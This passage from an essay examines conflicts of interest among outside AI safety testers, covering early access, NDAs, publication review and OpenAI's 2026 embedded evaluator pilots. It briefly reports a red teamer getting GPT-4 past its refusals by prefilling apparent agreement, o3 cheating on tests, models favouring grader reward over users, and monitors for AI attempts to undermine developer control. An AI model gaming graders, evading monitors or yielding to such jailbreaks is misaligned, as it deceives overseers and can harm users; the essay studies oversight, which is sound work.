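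Even without early access, Katz would very likely have run his bar exam test on GPT-4 within weeks of its release. In December 2022, he and Bommarito had published a study in which an earlier OpenAI model failed the multiple-choice part of the exam. Katz predicted that a language model would pass that part within 18 months, and he began working with GPT-4 soon afterwards.

But someone else might have run it sooner. Early access clearly made a difference here, because outsiders, however talented, cannot publish results from a model they cannot use, or sell a product that depends on it. Access therefore determined who could release a bar exam score on launch day and who could sell a GPT-4 legal assistant before then. The same people might or might not have succeeded later, and for Casetext the difference might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

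The evidence that early access caused the gains seems strongest for Casetext and the bar exam study, where being first brought customers and publicity. It is much weaker for ChemCrow, because another group kept pace without any known early access. The red-team role clearly made ControlPlane's advertisement possible, but nobody has shown that the advertisement brought in business. In the two strongest cases, OpenAI wanted the people involved to promote its model. Someone who signs a contract to test for risks and keep quiet until release has fewer ways to benefit.

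### What would a better comparison look like?

Comparing testers with the average researcher would exaggerate the effect of access, because testers are already experts. It would be better to compare how their output changed with how it changed for similar experts who had no access. Suppose testers each publish two relevant papers in the year before they get access and five in the year after, while similar experts go from two to four because a new model gives everyone more to write about. The testers' output has risen by three papers each, but only one of those can be attributed to access.

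Even this could mislead if the developer had noticed something the researcher studying the question could not, such as which experts were about to have a very productive year. Applicants who narrowly missed selection would make a better comparison group. If a developer ranks 100 applicants and accepts 40, those ranked 36 to 40 should be similar to those ranked 41 to 45. Talent would be unlikely to explain a large difference in what the two groups later publish or sell.

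A lottery would be better still. The developer could first decide which applicants were qualified, then draw names for the last few places. Since only chance would decide who got those places, any later difference between winners and losers that was too large to be luck would come from the access. The developer would give up little by doing this when it has more qualified applicants than places, but a lottery would not work for a test that only two or three people in the world can do.

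The timing of testers' gains can also help show what caused them. If the cause was a head start, testers should do especially well in the first weeks after release and lose their advantage as rivals catch up. If they were already better researchers, their lead should be about the same before they got access and years later. A gain in reputation might fit neither pattern, since it could grow as one invitation led to another.

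The main practical difficulty is that the groups are small. Suppose eight of 40 testers publish a paper within two months of a release, compared with four of 40 similar experts. The testers' rate is twice as high, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance. A convincing study would have to combine data from many releases, preferably by several developers. It would also need each tester's start date and the names of unsuccessful applicants, which usually only the developer has. OpenAI did not even name all of its GPT-4 red teamers.

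The public cases are also a biased sample, because people notice success. The Financial Times interviewed testers including a writing teacher at an American community college and a lawyer in Kenya, and far fewer people would notice if neither gained anything from the work. Looking only at ChemCrow and Casetext would make early access seem more valuable than it is for most testers. On the other hand, the public cases leave out any private advice or bets on release dates.

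## Do a tester's own interests change what it reports?

A tester's interests can affect a report even if every sentence in it is true. Testers decide which risks to look for, how hard to try, how often a failure must recur before they count it, and whether to describe it as moderate or serious. Careful people make these choices differently, so a tester can favour the ones that suit their interests without noticing.

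Some invented numbers show how much a tester's reporting rule can affect what it reports. Suppose a tester runs five independent tests for dangerous behaviour, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm on a safe model. If the tester publishes whenever at least one test is positive, it will report a problem with a safe model 41% of the time. Now suppose a model has a real flaw that appears in 60% of test runs. A tester who does three runs and reports the flaw only if it appears in all of them will fail to report it 78% of the time. Neither tester has fabricated anything, and the first could defend its rule as caution and the second as rigour.

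### Which way do interests push?

Some interests favour a lenient report and others an alarming one.

| Tester's interest | Likely effect on the report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the next model | Lenient | The developer decides whom to invite |
| A contract or job with the developer | Lenient | Few people hire a harsh critic |
| Shares in the developer | Lenient | Bad news could lower their value |
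| Money from the developer's competitor | Alarming | The competitor gains if the model looks unsafe |
| A safety product to sell | Alarming | Customers buy more protection when a risk looks large |
| A research career | Alarming, as a rule | A model that deceives its testers makes a better paper than one that does not |

Future access matters to almost every outside tester, paid or not. A developer can leave a tester off the next list without giving a reason, so it doesn't need to threaten anyone.

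Job offers affect individuals rather than organisations. METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out from METR's own disclosures that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. People also move from AI companies to evaluators, as Tom Cunningham did when he left OpenAI for METR. He then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. A former employee might be too kind to old colleagues or too hard on them, so the direction of any bias is difficult to guess. Nothing public suggests that either person changed a finding.

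Donors can have mixed interests too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the funding of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, and finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that pay for evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had a name like "Cleaner Futures". The comparison is fair on public trust, but the likely effect on findings is less clear. A donor with shares in an AI company loses money if a report hurts the company. But the same donor may be giving because they fear an AI catastrophe, and an evaluator that found little danger would have a weaker case for its next grant.

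A tester's opposing interests do not necessarily cancel out. A tester could exaggerate the danger of AI in general, which helps sell its services, while going easy on the company that gives it access. It might then report that the risks are grave but that this developer is handling them well. That would suit both the tester and the developer, and a reader might take the alarming tone as a sign of independence.

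### A GPT-4 tester who lost access

Nathan Labenz has described in detail how he lost his place on OpenAI's red team in 2022. He worked at Waymark, which makes video adverts with AI and was an early OpenAI customer. Waymark received GPT-4 that August through a customer preview, and Labenz then asked to join the safety testing. In Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay from November 2023, he writes that he tested the model for two months, 80 hours a week, without pay. He estimates that the red team had about 30 members, only half of whom were really engaged.

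Late in the project, OpenAI gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse unsafe requests. Labenz asked it how to kill as many people as possible, and it refused. He then added a few words to make it look as if the model had already agreed to help, and it answered. When he reported this, OpenAI's staff said they could not reproduce it, so he offered them screenshots.

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the release of GPT-4 but doubted that the company could control more powerful successors. He asked about its safety plans, and staff said they could not tell him. He then described the situation to a few friends in AI safety, who suggested that he speak to OpenAI's board. The board member he met had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Soon afterwards, the team running the project removed Labenz from it, after another red teamer had told OpenAI about his conversations.

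The account does not quite support reading this as punishment for a critical finding, since Labenz had been sending OpenAI critical reports for some time and had kept his access. The company told him the reason was that he had been talking to people outside it, which was true. A developer can reasonably object when a tester describes a secret product to friends. But Labenz says he turned to others only after OpenAI refused to answer his questions, and one of them was a board member, who is hardly an outsider.

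The account is also one-sided. Labenz told the 80,000 Hours podcast that retelling might have slightly distorted his memory of the board meeting. He added that his dialogue with OpenAI improved after his removal, and that the company told him it had learned from the project and would do some things differently.

Labenz's later conduct is better evidence that testers hold back. One of his red-team prompts got GPT-4 to carry out spear phishing, a scam that targets a particular person. He found that it worked on every version of the model until GPT-4 Turbo, which refused the original wording but still complied with a subtler one. He kept quiet about this until November 2023, partly because he did not want to popularise a criminal technique and partly, he admits, because he worried about "damaging my relationship with OpenAI".

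By then he had been off the red team for a year, so he was not protecting his place on it. His company had been an OpenAI customer, and he hosted a podcast about AI, so he presumably had other reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. This is only one person's experience, but testers seldom have reason to admit such a motive, and few readers would learn that a finding was missing.

### Goodfire's ties to two competitors

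Goodfire, one of the four organisations OpenAI chose as embedded evaluators, has had financial ties to Anthropic since its first funding round, which included money from the Anthology Fund, led jointly by Anthropic and the investment firm Menlo Ventures. In April 2025 Menlo led Goodfire's $50 million Series A round and Anthropic took part, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025). Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* says this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company.

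OpenAI became interested in Goodfire in the summer of 2026, when its staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Mowshowitz relays the report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

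OpenAI announced Goodfire's new role on 16 November 2026. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, but they will publish some of them.

The 2025 investment and the 2026 assessment are well established, but the evidence for the acquisition talks comes from The Information's reporting. It is unclear whether Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, and Bak-Coleman leaves the question open. The Information called Goodfire "Anthropic-backed" in November 2026, which suggests that Anthropic still does, but journalists also use such phrases when an investor no longer holds a stake. The announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

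If Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire, its interests conflict. It competes with OpenAI, so it would gain from a damaging report about OpenAI's models, but as a shareholder it would also gain if Goodfire pleased OpenAI and won more work, or if OpenAI bought Goodfire. The size of Anthropic's stake is not public, but a hypothetical 2% stake would bring in about $100 million if Goodfire sold for $5 billion. A tester backed by a competitor of OpenAI is therefore not necessarily biased against OpenAI.

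In other fields, a tie to a competitor still counts as a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman notes that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology apply this rule to the experts who write their treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a company whose drug competes with one in the guideline can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

OpenAI is probably the stronger influence on Goodfire itself, because Goodfire already has Anthropic's money, while OpenAI can still offer more access, more work or another bid. Goodfire's leaders refused a very large sum, so they are evidently not willing to sell at just any price, but they may simply expect the company to be worth more later. A successful project at OpenAI would help raise its value.

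Goodfire also has a reason to do honest work. OpenAI's researchers want to find faults in their training runs, and they could waste a great deal of computing time if they get a reassuring but wrong answer. Goodfire has much less reason to flatter them in private than to flatter OpenAI in public, so any bias is more likely to show in what Goodfire publishes, including the findings it omits. The assessment has only just been announced, so it is too early to look for such bias.

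### Evaluators with products to sell

In January 2026, Apollo Research changed from a nonprofit project to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its work was growing quickly and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The new company raised money from investors and set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents. One of these tools, Watcher, monitors coding agents. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* describes Watcher as part of the company's research on monitoring.

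Apollo planned to offer its products first to companies at the forefront of developing or using AI agents. Some of the developers it evaluates fit that description, so Apollo could be reporting on potential customers. A banner for Watcher runs across Apollo's website, including the page announcing its OpenAI pilot.

A company that sells monitoring has an incentive to exaggerate how often AI models misbehave. In September 2026 Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. This scientific claim may well be correct, but it is also a good argument for buying better tools. Apollo was warning about scheming before it had a product, so the product cannot have been the original cause of its views. A commercial motive can't be ruled out entirely, though, because Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might one day become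 a for-profit company.

The commercial interest is also more specific than wanting alarming results. One of the four questions in the Apollo Research pilot is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to undermine its developer's control. Few customers would want a monitor if such attempts never happened or if monitors could not detect them. Sales would benefit most from a finding that the danger is real but a good monitor can catch it. That finding may also be true, so readers should check whether the tests could have shown instead that the attempts don't happen or that monitors miss them.

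Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on a study's outcome, bars other grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates, and removes any employee with a financial interest in a developer from work on that developer. These are sensible rules against leniency, but they do little about the conflict created by Apollo's own product, Watcher, because everyone at Apollo has some interest in its success and the company cannot recuse its whole staff.

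Apollo also reserved two seats on its future board for directors independent of the company and its funders. These directors may put the mission ahead of other considerations. This could stop investors from abandoning safety research altogether, but it would have less influence on a researcher deciding whether to call a result "concerning".

Transluce has a milder version of the same interest. It offers Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave, and its agreement with OpenAI allows it to use some of its own tools in the pilot. If Docent uncovers something important in the pilot, more people will want to use it. Transluce has less to gain from a sale because it is a nonprofit with no shareholders, but it might still be reluctant to report that its tool had missed something.

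Excluding every evaluator that sells a tool would be a mistake, because people who build monitors often know how monitors fail, and their tools can improve a test. As a practical compromise, an evaluator could leave its own product out of the conclusions or test it alongside a competitor's.

### What happens in medicine and accounting?

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews and combines medical research, has examined whether drug and device studies turn out differently when the manufacturer pays for them. The 2017 edition of its review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues), gathered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out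 of 100 sponsored ones would.

On the usual checks, the sponsored studies were about as good as the others, so poor methods did not explain the difference. They were also better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. The bias probably came from choices that those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative or not publishing a disappointing trial. Companies may also pay mainly for trials they expect to succeed, which would raise the figure without any dishonesty. AI testers make similar choices when they decide which attacks to try and which results to include.

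Red teamers look for harm, so the medical evidence on side effects is the most useful for AI, but it is also the weakest. The review had very little data on whether sponsorship affected these findings. Compared with other studies, sponsored ones could have been anywhere from about a third less likely to almost three times as likely to report favourable results on harm.

Accounting is a closer comparison, because a company chooses and pays the auditors who check its accounts. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that few auditors decide to be corrupt. They describe a gradual process they call "moral seduction". An auditor accepts one doubtful figure to keep a client happy. The next year a slightly more doubtful figure seems normal, and the auditor sincerely believes each decision was fair.

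Experiments by some of the same researchers support that article's theory. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe a study in which volunteers estimated the value of a fictional company for sale. Some played the buyer's auditor and others the seller's. The researchers then asked for private estimates and offered a reward for accuracy. The sellers' auditors still gave values about 30% higher, on average, than the buyers' auditors, even though everyone had the same information.

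This result is worrying for AI testing because the volunteers had no real client to please. Taking a side for a few minutes was enough to bias them, and a reward for accuracy did not remove the bias. The researchers found a similar bias when working auditors judged ambiguous accounts, and a later field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found that pollution auditors wrote biased reports, so professional training may not prevent the problem. A tester who sincerely feels impartial may therefore be biased.

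The evidence from both fields is mostly of leniency towards whoever pays. There is much less evidence about whether someone with a safety product exaggerates danger. That bias seems plausible, but the case for it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on data.

The size of the effect in medicine or accounting also cannot simply be applied to AI. To measure it directly, researchers would give paid, unpaid and uninvited testers the same version of a model, with the same access and time, and compare how serious they judged its flaws to be. Comparing the testers' published reports would not be enough, because uninvited testers usually have only the released product and could find fewer dangerous abilities even if nobody was biased.

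### Does reputation keep testers honest?

Evaluators can reply that their reputation is worth more than any single contract. If readers stop believing an evaluator, its approval becomes useless to developers too, so even a selfish tester has reason to be accurate. Several evaluators have also published findings that a developer would not have welcomed.

When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, METR complained publicly that it had had relatively little time to test the model, and reported that o3 tended to cheat on tests to raise its score, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising on safety, but it did not stop working with METR. By November 2026 the two had agreed on plans for two further assessments. One was to cover misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage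 of training that rewards a model for good results.

Apollo Research's experience was similar. Its joint research with OpenAI showed that, as training went on, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what the user had asked for. The finding was unflattering to OpenAI's training methods, but OpenAI still invited Apollo to work inside the company.

These cases are good evidence that a developer will sometimes tolerate criticism, but weaker evidence that testers report against their own interests. METR's complaint about time was also an argument for giving METR more time, and a model that cheats on tests is an interesting research finding. Both were useful to METR, though unwelcome to OpenAI. Stronger evidence would be a finding that hurt the evaluator, such as a report from Apollo that customers had little need for a monitor like Watcher.

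The published cases also cannot show how often testers soften or drop a finding. If a nervous evaluator removed one serious criticism from each of 10 reports, and a bolder one published a single harsh report, the public would see the harsh report but not the 10 missing criticisms. Labenz's year of silence is a rare example of such an omission, and it is known only because he chose to talk about it.

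METR is also unusually well protected, because it is so well known that a developer who dropped it after a critical report would attract bad publicity. A small security firm or an individual expert lacks this protection, because few people would notice if a developer stopped working with them. Concern for their reputation can even make these testers less honest, since they may want developers to see them as easy to work with.

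An auditor's reputation is not enough to guarantee accurate reports. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had its whole business to lose when it approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. Damage to its reputation contributed to its collapse in 2002, but only after the errors were public and investors had lost their money.

Reputation therefore works best when others can soon check a tester's findings. If an evaluator declares a chatbot safe and thousands of users break its safeguards on launch day, the mistake is obvious within hours. If it makes the same mistake about a model that the developer uses only internally, outsiders may never find out.

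## How do companies' contracts limit what testers may do with their access?

The simplest contract a tester can sign is an NDA, which on its own does little to stop the tester from profiting. It forbids testers from revealing what they learn, but not necessarily from using it to bet on a launch date or redesign a product. When OpenAI invited applications to its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it told applicants that the work would come under an NDA and that some of it might stay secret indefinitely.

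In its call for applications, OpenAI listed "No conflicts of interest" among the qualities it was looking for, but did not define a conflict. It also asked for demonstrated expertise. Most experts in chemistry or cybersecurity have papers to write or clients to serve, so a strict reading would have excluded many of the people OpenAI wanted. OpenAI probably meant something narrower, such as a job with a competing AI company.

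OpenAI also pointed out that it had published many red-team findings itself, in blog posts and in system cards, the safety reports it releases with its models. The public therefore learns some of what the testing found, but OpenAI chooses which findings to publish.

### Using secrets and publishing research

OpenAI's later contracts are much stricter. In 2025 OpenAI published sample terms from its agreements with outside assessors, which bar them from using confidential information "in any way, commercially or otherwise" except to do their work for OpenAI. Confidential information includes anything the tester learns about OpenAI's business, products or research, so betting on an unannounced launch date or designing a product around an ability that only testers know about would almost certainly break the contract.

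The terms make an exception for research. Testers may use their results in academic papers if the use is not commercial, the paper reveals nothing confidential without written permission, and OpenAI approves it in writing before publication. A chemist may therefore be able to publish results that a start-up could not use in a product. It is less clear whether the exception covers a security firm that publishes a research paper partly to attract clients.

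Confidential information also includes everything an unreleased model produces, and the terms treat each version of a model separately. Suppose a chemist tests a March version and OpenAI releases an improved version in May. OpenAI never released the March version, so its answers are still confidential, and the chemist needs permission to publish them. The chemist can repeat the experiment on the May version, and still has most of the head start because the questions and analysis are ready.

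This rule can also hide a safety problem. If the March version helped with a dangerous experiment and the May version refused, readers might never learn about the problem. That matters if OpenAI's own staff were using the March version in the meantime.

One set of terms, apparently from a separate agreement with researchers, lifts the confidentiality restrictions on most information after two years, when few facts about a model will still give anyone a commercial advantage. However, trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets, and a developer has good reason to interpret that category broadly.

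The same agreement does not restrict information that a tester's colleagues develop independently, if they have had no access to OpenAI's secrets. A large security firm could therefore have two employees test a model while a separate team builds a protection tool for it, which a consultant working alone cannot do. The exception is reasonable, since otherwise one employee's testing could stop a whole company from working on AI, but it means the purpose limit restricts small firms more than large ones.

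Some of the 2025 terms made the contract confidential, so a tester could not tell readers which restrictions had shaped its report unless OpenAI gave permission. The embedded pilots of 2026 are more open about their restrictions.

### What each clause takes away

Contracts and recent negotiations include eight main limits on what testers may do with their access. Each removes only part of the advantage described earlier.

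| Clause | What the tester loses | What the tester keeps |
|---|---|---|
| NDA | The chance to publish early or pass secrets to others | Private use of the secrets, unless another clause forbids it |
| Purpose limit | Bets, side projects and products based on secret information | Skill with the model and the prestige of having tested it |
| Fixed publication date | The chance to reveal the model before its release | A finished paper, ready for release day |
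| Publication review | The right to print secrets, and often some time | Ideas and methods |
| Staff screening | Places for the people with the clearest outside interests | Interests that everyone at the organisation shares |
| Secure machines on site | Copies of files, data and testing software | Memory and practice |
| Cool-off period | A quick product launch, job or contract | Whatever is still valuable after the wait |
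| Limit on work for competitors | A direct way to carry know-how to another developer | Know-how that the tester can use after the limit ends |

Publication review can have the useful side effect of cancelling a tester's head start. In the earlier example of a race to publish, a tester with a four-week head start had a 40% chance of beating nine rivals, who do not need the developer's approval. If the developer spends four weeks reviewing the tester's finished paper, the delay offsets the head start, and the tester's chance falls to 10%, the same as each rival's. This holds however much finishing times vary, so a review that matches the head start is more reliable than guessing how long a publication ban should last.

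A developer that chooses how fast to review each paper could favor flattering ones. A one-week review would leave the tester with a 33% chance of publishing first. If the developer approved flattering papers in a week but took four weeks over critical ones, a flattering paper would have more than three times a critical paper's chance of coming first, even if the developer censored nothing. A fixed review period for every paper would prevent this, but the terms that OpenAI published in 2025 set no deadline for its review.

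The right length for a cool-off period depends on its purpose. A month might be enough to stop a security consultant from launching a tool before competitors can match it. A ban on taking a job with the developer would probably need to last longer, perhaps a year, so that evaluators do not write their reports with an offer in mind. A waiting period before an assessment keeps people who recently left a developer from judging work they helped produce.

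Long cool-off periods between assessments increase the number of evaluators needed, and few people are qualified. Suppose four developers each host six evaluators throughout the year, in assessments that last four months. Without cool-off periods, 24 people can do the work. If each person has to wait six months between assessments, they can work only four months out of every ten, so the same programme needs 60 people. Evaluators could avoid the wait by staying with one developer, if the contract allowed it, but they would then grow closer to the company they were supposed to judge.

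### The embedded pilots at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators see more than earlier testers did, so their contracts matter more. In September 2026 OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessments in a document by Lama Ahmad, who also co-wrote the 2024 white paper that warned about "picking early winners". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles would give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and would let developers ask for redactions.

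On 16 November, OpenAI announced its four assessors and the protocols for their work. The protocols cover the scope of each assessment, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, and publication. In 2023, OpenAI asked for red teamers without conflicts. Another of the protocols, on "Conflict disclosures & cool off periods", suggests that it now accepts that assessors will have some, and requires them to disclose these and sometimes observe a cooling-off period.

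Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. For six weeks from early December, its team will work at OpenAI's offices on devices that OpenAI supplies. The team will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It will also have access to selected safety tests and many records from earlier training and testing. Transluce is unpaid, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because the two organisations plan a larger assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details.

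OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening could catch an evaluator who owns shares in a competitor or is about to join one. It could also give OpenAI a pretext for rejecting an evaluator who has criticised it. Screening would be easier to trust if the developer had to give its reasons for rejecting someone and the evaluator could publish them.

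Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted version.

Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the same committee. If that isn't enough, it can go to the committee directly. This is a safeguard because someone other than the managers being assessed will see the whole report. But the committee belongs to the foundation's board, so it is less independent than an outside arbitrator.

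Apollo Research will publish two reports on its four-month pilot. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot.

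The most unusual restriction is on publishing what OpenAI employees say. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was off for part of a training run, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could prove it from other evidence. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks and might improve accuracy, but it does nothing to help Apollo's competitors.

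OpenAI also limits which of its employees Apollo may talk to freely, NPR reported. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. An engineer who wants to report a problem privately may still decide that approaching Apollo is too risky.

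METR plans to assess a single training run first and would set its own priorities within it. Limiting METR to one run seems easier to defend than limiting which questions it may ask. Goodfire's experience debugging OpenAI's training runs could be valuable to other customers, so a limit on what it may use its access for and a rule about competitors would matter more for Goodfire than for an evaluator that only writes reports.

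Anthropic's stated position is similar to OpenAI's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two months later, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment. This is consistent with Amodei's statement, which covered findings but not the evidence behind them.

### How secrecy can hide findings

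Developers and evaluators argued over these terms in private before the pilots began. Two anonymous people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026). The talks were still going on in October. Transluce's editorial control suggests that evaluators later got at least some of what they wanted.

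The companies' fear is reasonable, because evaluators could pass on know-how without copying a document or intending harm. Both companies could also lose a lot if their methods leaked, since investors may value each at a trillion dollars or more.

The same facts can be both trade secrets and safety evidence. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a developer might have found a cheap way to train a model that also makes it more likely to deceive its users. The method is valuable because nobody else knows about it, but readers can't understand the danger without knowing something about the method.

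The two sides discussed other ways to prevent leaks, including having the developer's employees observe evaluators as they work. An observer could notice someone copying data or working on a private project. But the observer would also see which problems the evaluators were investigating, and employees might speak less openly to evaluators with a colleague watching.

They also discussed a ban on working at two developers at once. If the ban applied to whole organisations, METR might have to choose between Anthropic, where it has worked internally, and OpenAI, which it plans to assess. If it applied only to individuals, METR could use separate teams, although colleagues in the same office could still share what they had learned. Neither version would necessarily cover a financial tie, such as Anthropic's investment in Goodfire.

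A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to distinguish cooperating with evaluators from leaking. The company fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, over an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 1 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). In an open letter a week later, the three denied mishandling sensitive information.

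Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right because the information in question is confidential.

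The three were employees, so the contracts that bind outside testers did not apply to them. Their case matters because outside evaluators depend on employees to help them understand what they are seeing. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so sharing some information with outsiders was part of his job. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, also links the dismissed researchers to that investigation.

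The researchers warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. If so, evaluators will learn less even when their contracts allow them to ask. OpenAI could reduce this fear by giving employees a clear written list of what they may tell assessors. This would help honest employees and make real leaks easier to identify.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise on access?

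On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics argue that the November pilots fall far short of this. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. He was in open dispute with the company by then, but others with less reason to be bitter agree with him. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and praised the choice of assessors, but still concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment.

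Apollo has made the most specific complaint. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the pilot as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that it might be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

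Apollo has a stake in this complaint because it benefits from wider access, but it had raised its concerns before OpenAI announced the pilot. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Apollo also accepted the work and criticised the terms publicly, which is evidence that its right to discuss them has some practical value.

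Ahmad said the assessors have deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says that nobody has yet established standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is a reasonable argument for starting with pilots, but the pilots do not provide the access Altman promised. An employee can usually follow a problem from one system to another, while Transluce has to ask OpenAI each time it wants to see more.

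Limiting the purposes for which evaluators may use their access is a better way to keep competition fair than narrowing the access itself, because it lets them see more while restricting what they can later do with what they learn. Narrow access does prevent some conflicts, since an evaluator who sees only one training run cannot sell advice about the others. But it restricts honest evaluators as much as opportunists and may leave both unable to assess the risk.

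### Which clauses protect fairness without limiting conclusions?

A clause that exists only to keep competition fair should work the same way whether the report is good or bad for the developer. Purpose limits meet this standard, because a tester who finds nothing wrong still cannot bet on the launch date. Secure machines and cool-off periods also meet it if the developer applies them consistently. None of these measures requires any change to the report.

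An open-ended right to approve publications fails the test because the developer could use it to block criticism, even if it never does. The developer needs some way to protect its secrets, but the contract could give it a fixed number of days to request redactions and require a reason for each. If the two sides disagreed, someone they both trust could read the passage and decide. The evaluator would publish on the agreed date, with any disputed passages removed, without waiting for permission.

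The ban on publishing results about internal-only models does little for fairness, because other researchers cannot use those models and so are not competing to publish about them. The ban may protect trade secrets, but it also hides results on the models the public knows least about. If Transluce finds a serious flaw in one, the board's committee will learn about it, but the public may not.

Developers could often protect their methods without hiding an evaluator's conclusions. Both OpenAI and Apollo want evaluators to check specific safety claims. If a developer claimed that its monitor catches at least 95% of a model's attempts to disable safeguards, an evaluator could report that the claim was false without describing how the monitor works. Readers would know the result, though they would have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

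Enforcement is a weakness of all these clauses. Suppose a tester could make $100,000 by secretly using what it learned, and the developer would catch one such case in 20. It would take a penalty of more than $2 million to deter a tester who cared only about money. The people who lose out, such as competing researchers, generally cannot enforce a contract they did not sign. The developer can, but it has little reason to sue a useful tester for gaining an advantage over somebody else.

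A contract cannot make testers forget how to use a model well, so sharing what they learned would do more for fairness than restricting them. The contract could require testers to write down the prompting methods and settings that worked best, leaving out anything dangerous, and the developer could publish these notes on release day. The testers' rivals would still have less practice, but they would not have to spend weeks rediscovering the basics. Publishing the notes would not change the evaluators' conclusions.

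## What must testers disclose, and does disclosure help?

Readers of a test report cannot enforce the tester's contract, but they can take the tester's interests into account if the report discloses them. AEF-1 is the main attempt to standardise what AI testers disclose. It is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of 12 research organisations whose funding Bak-Coleman traced.

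### What does AEF-1 require?

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, sets out conditions that should be true of a finished evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. One condition is that the "system provider" (the developer) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".

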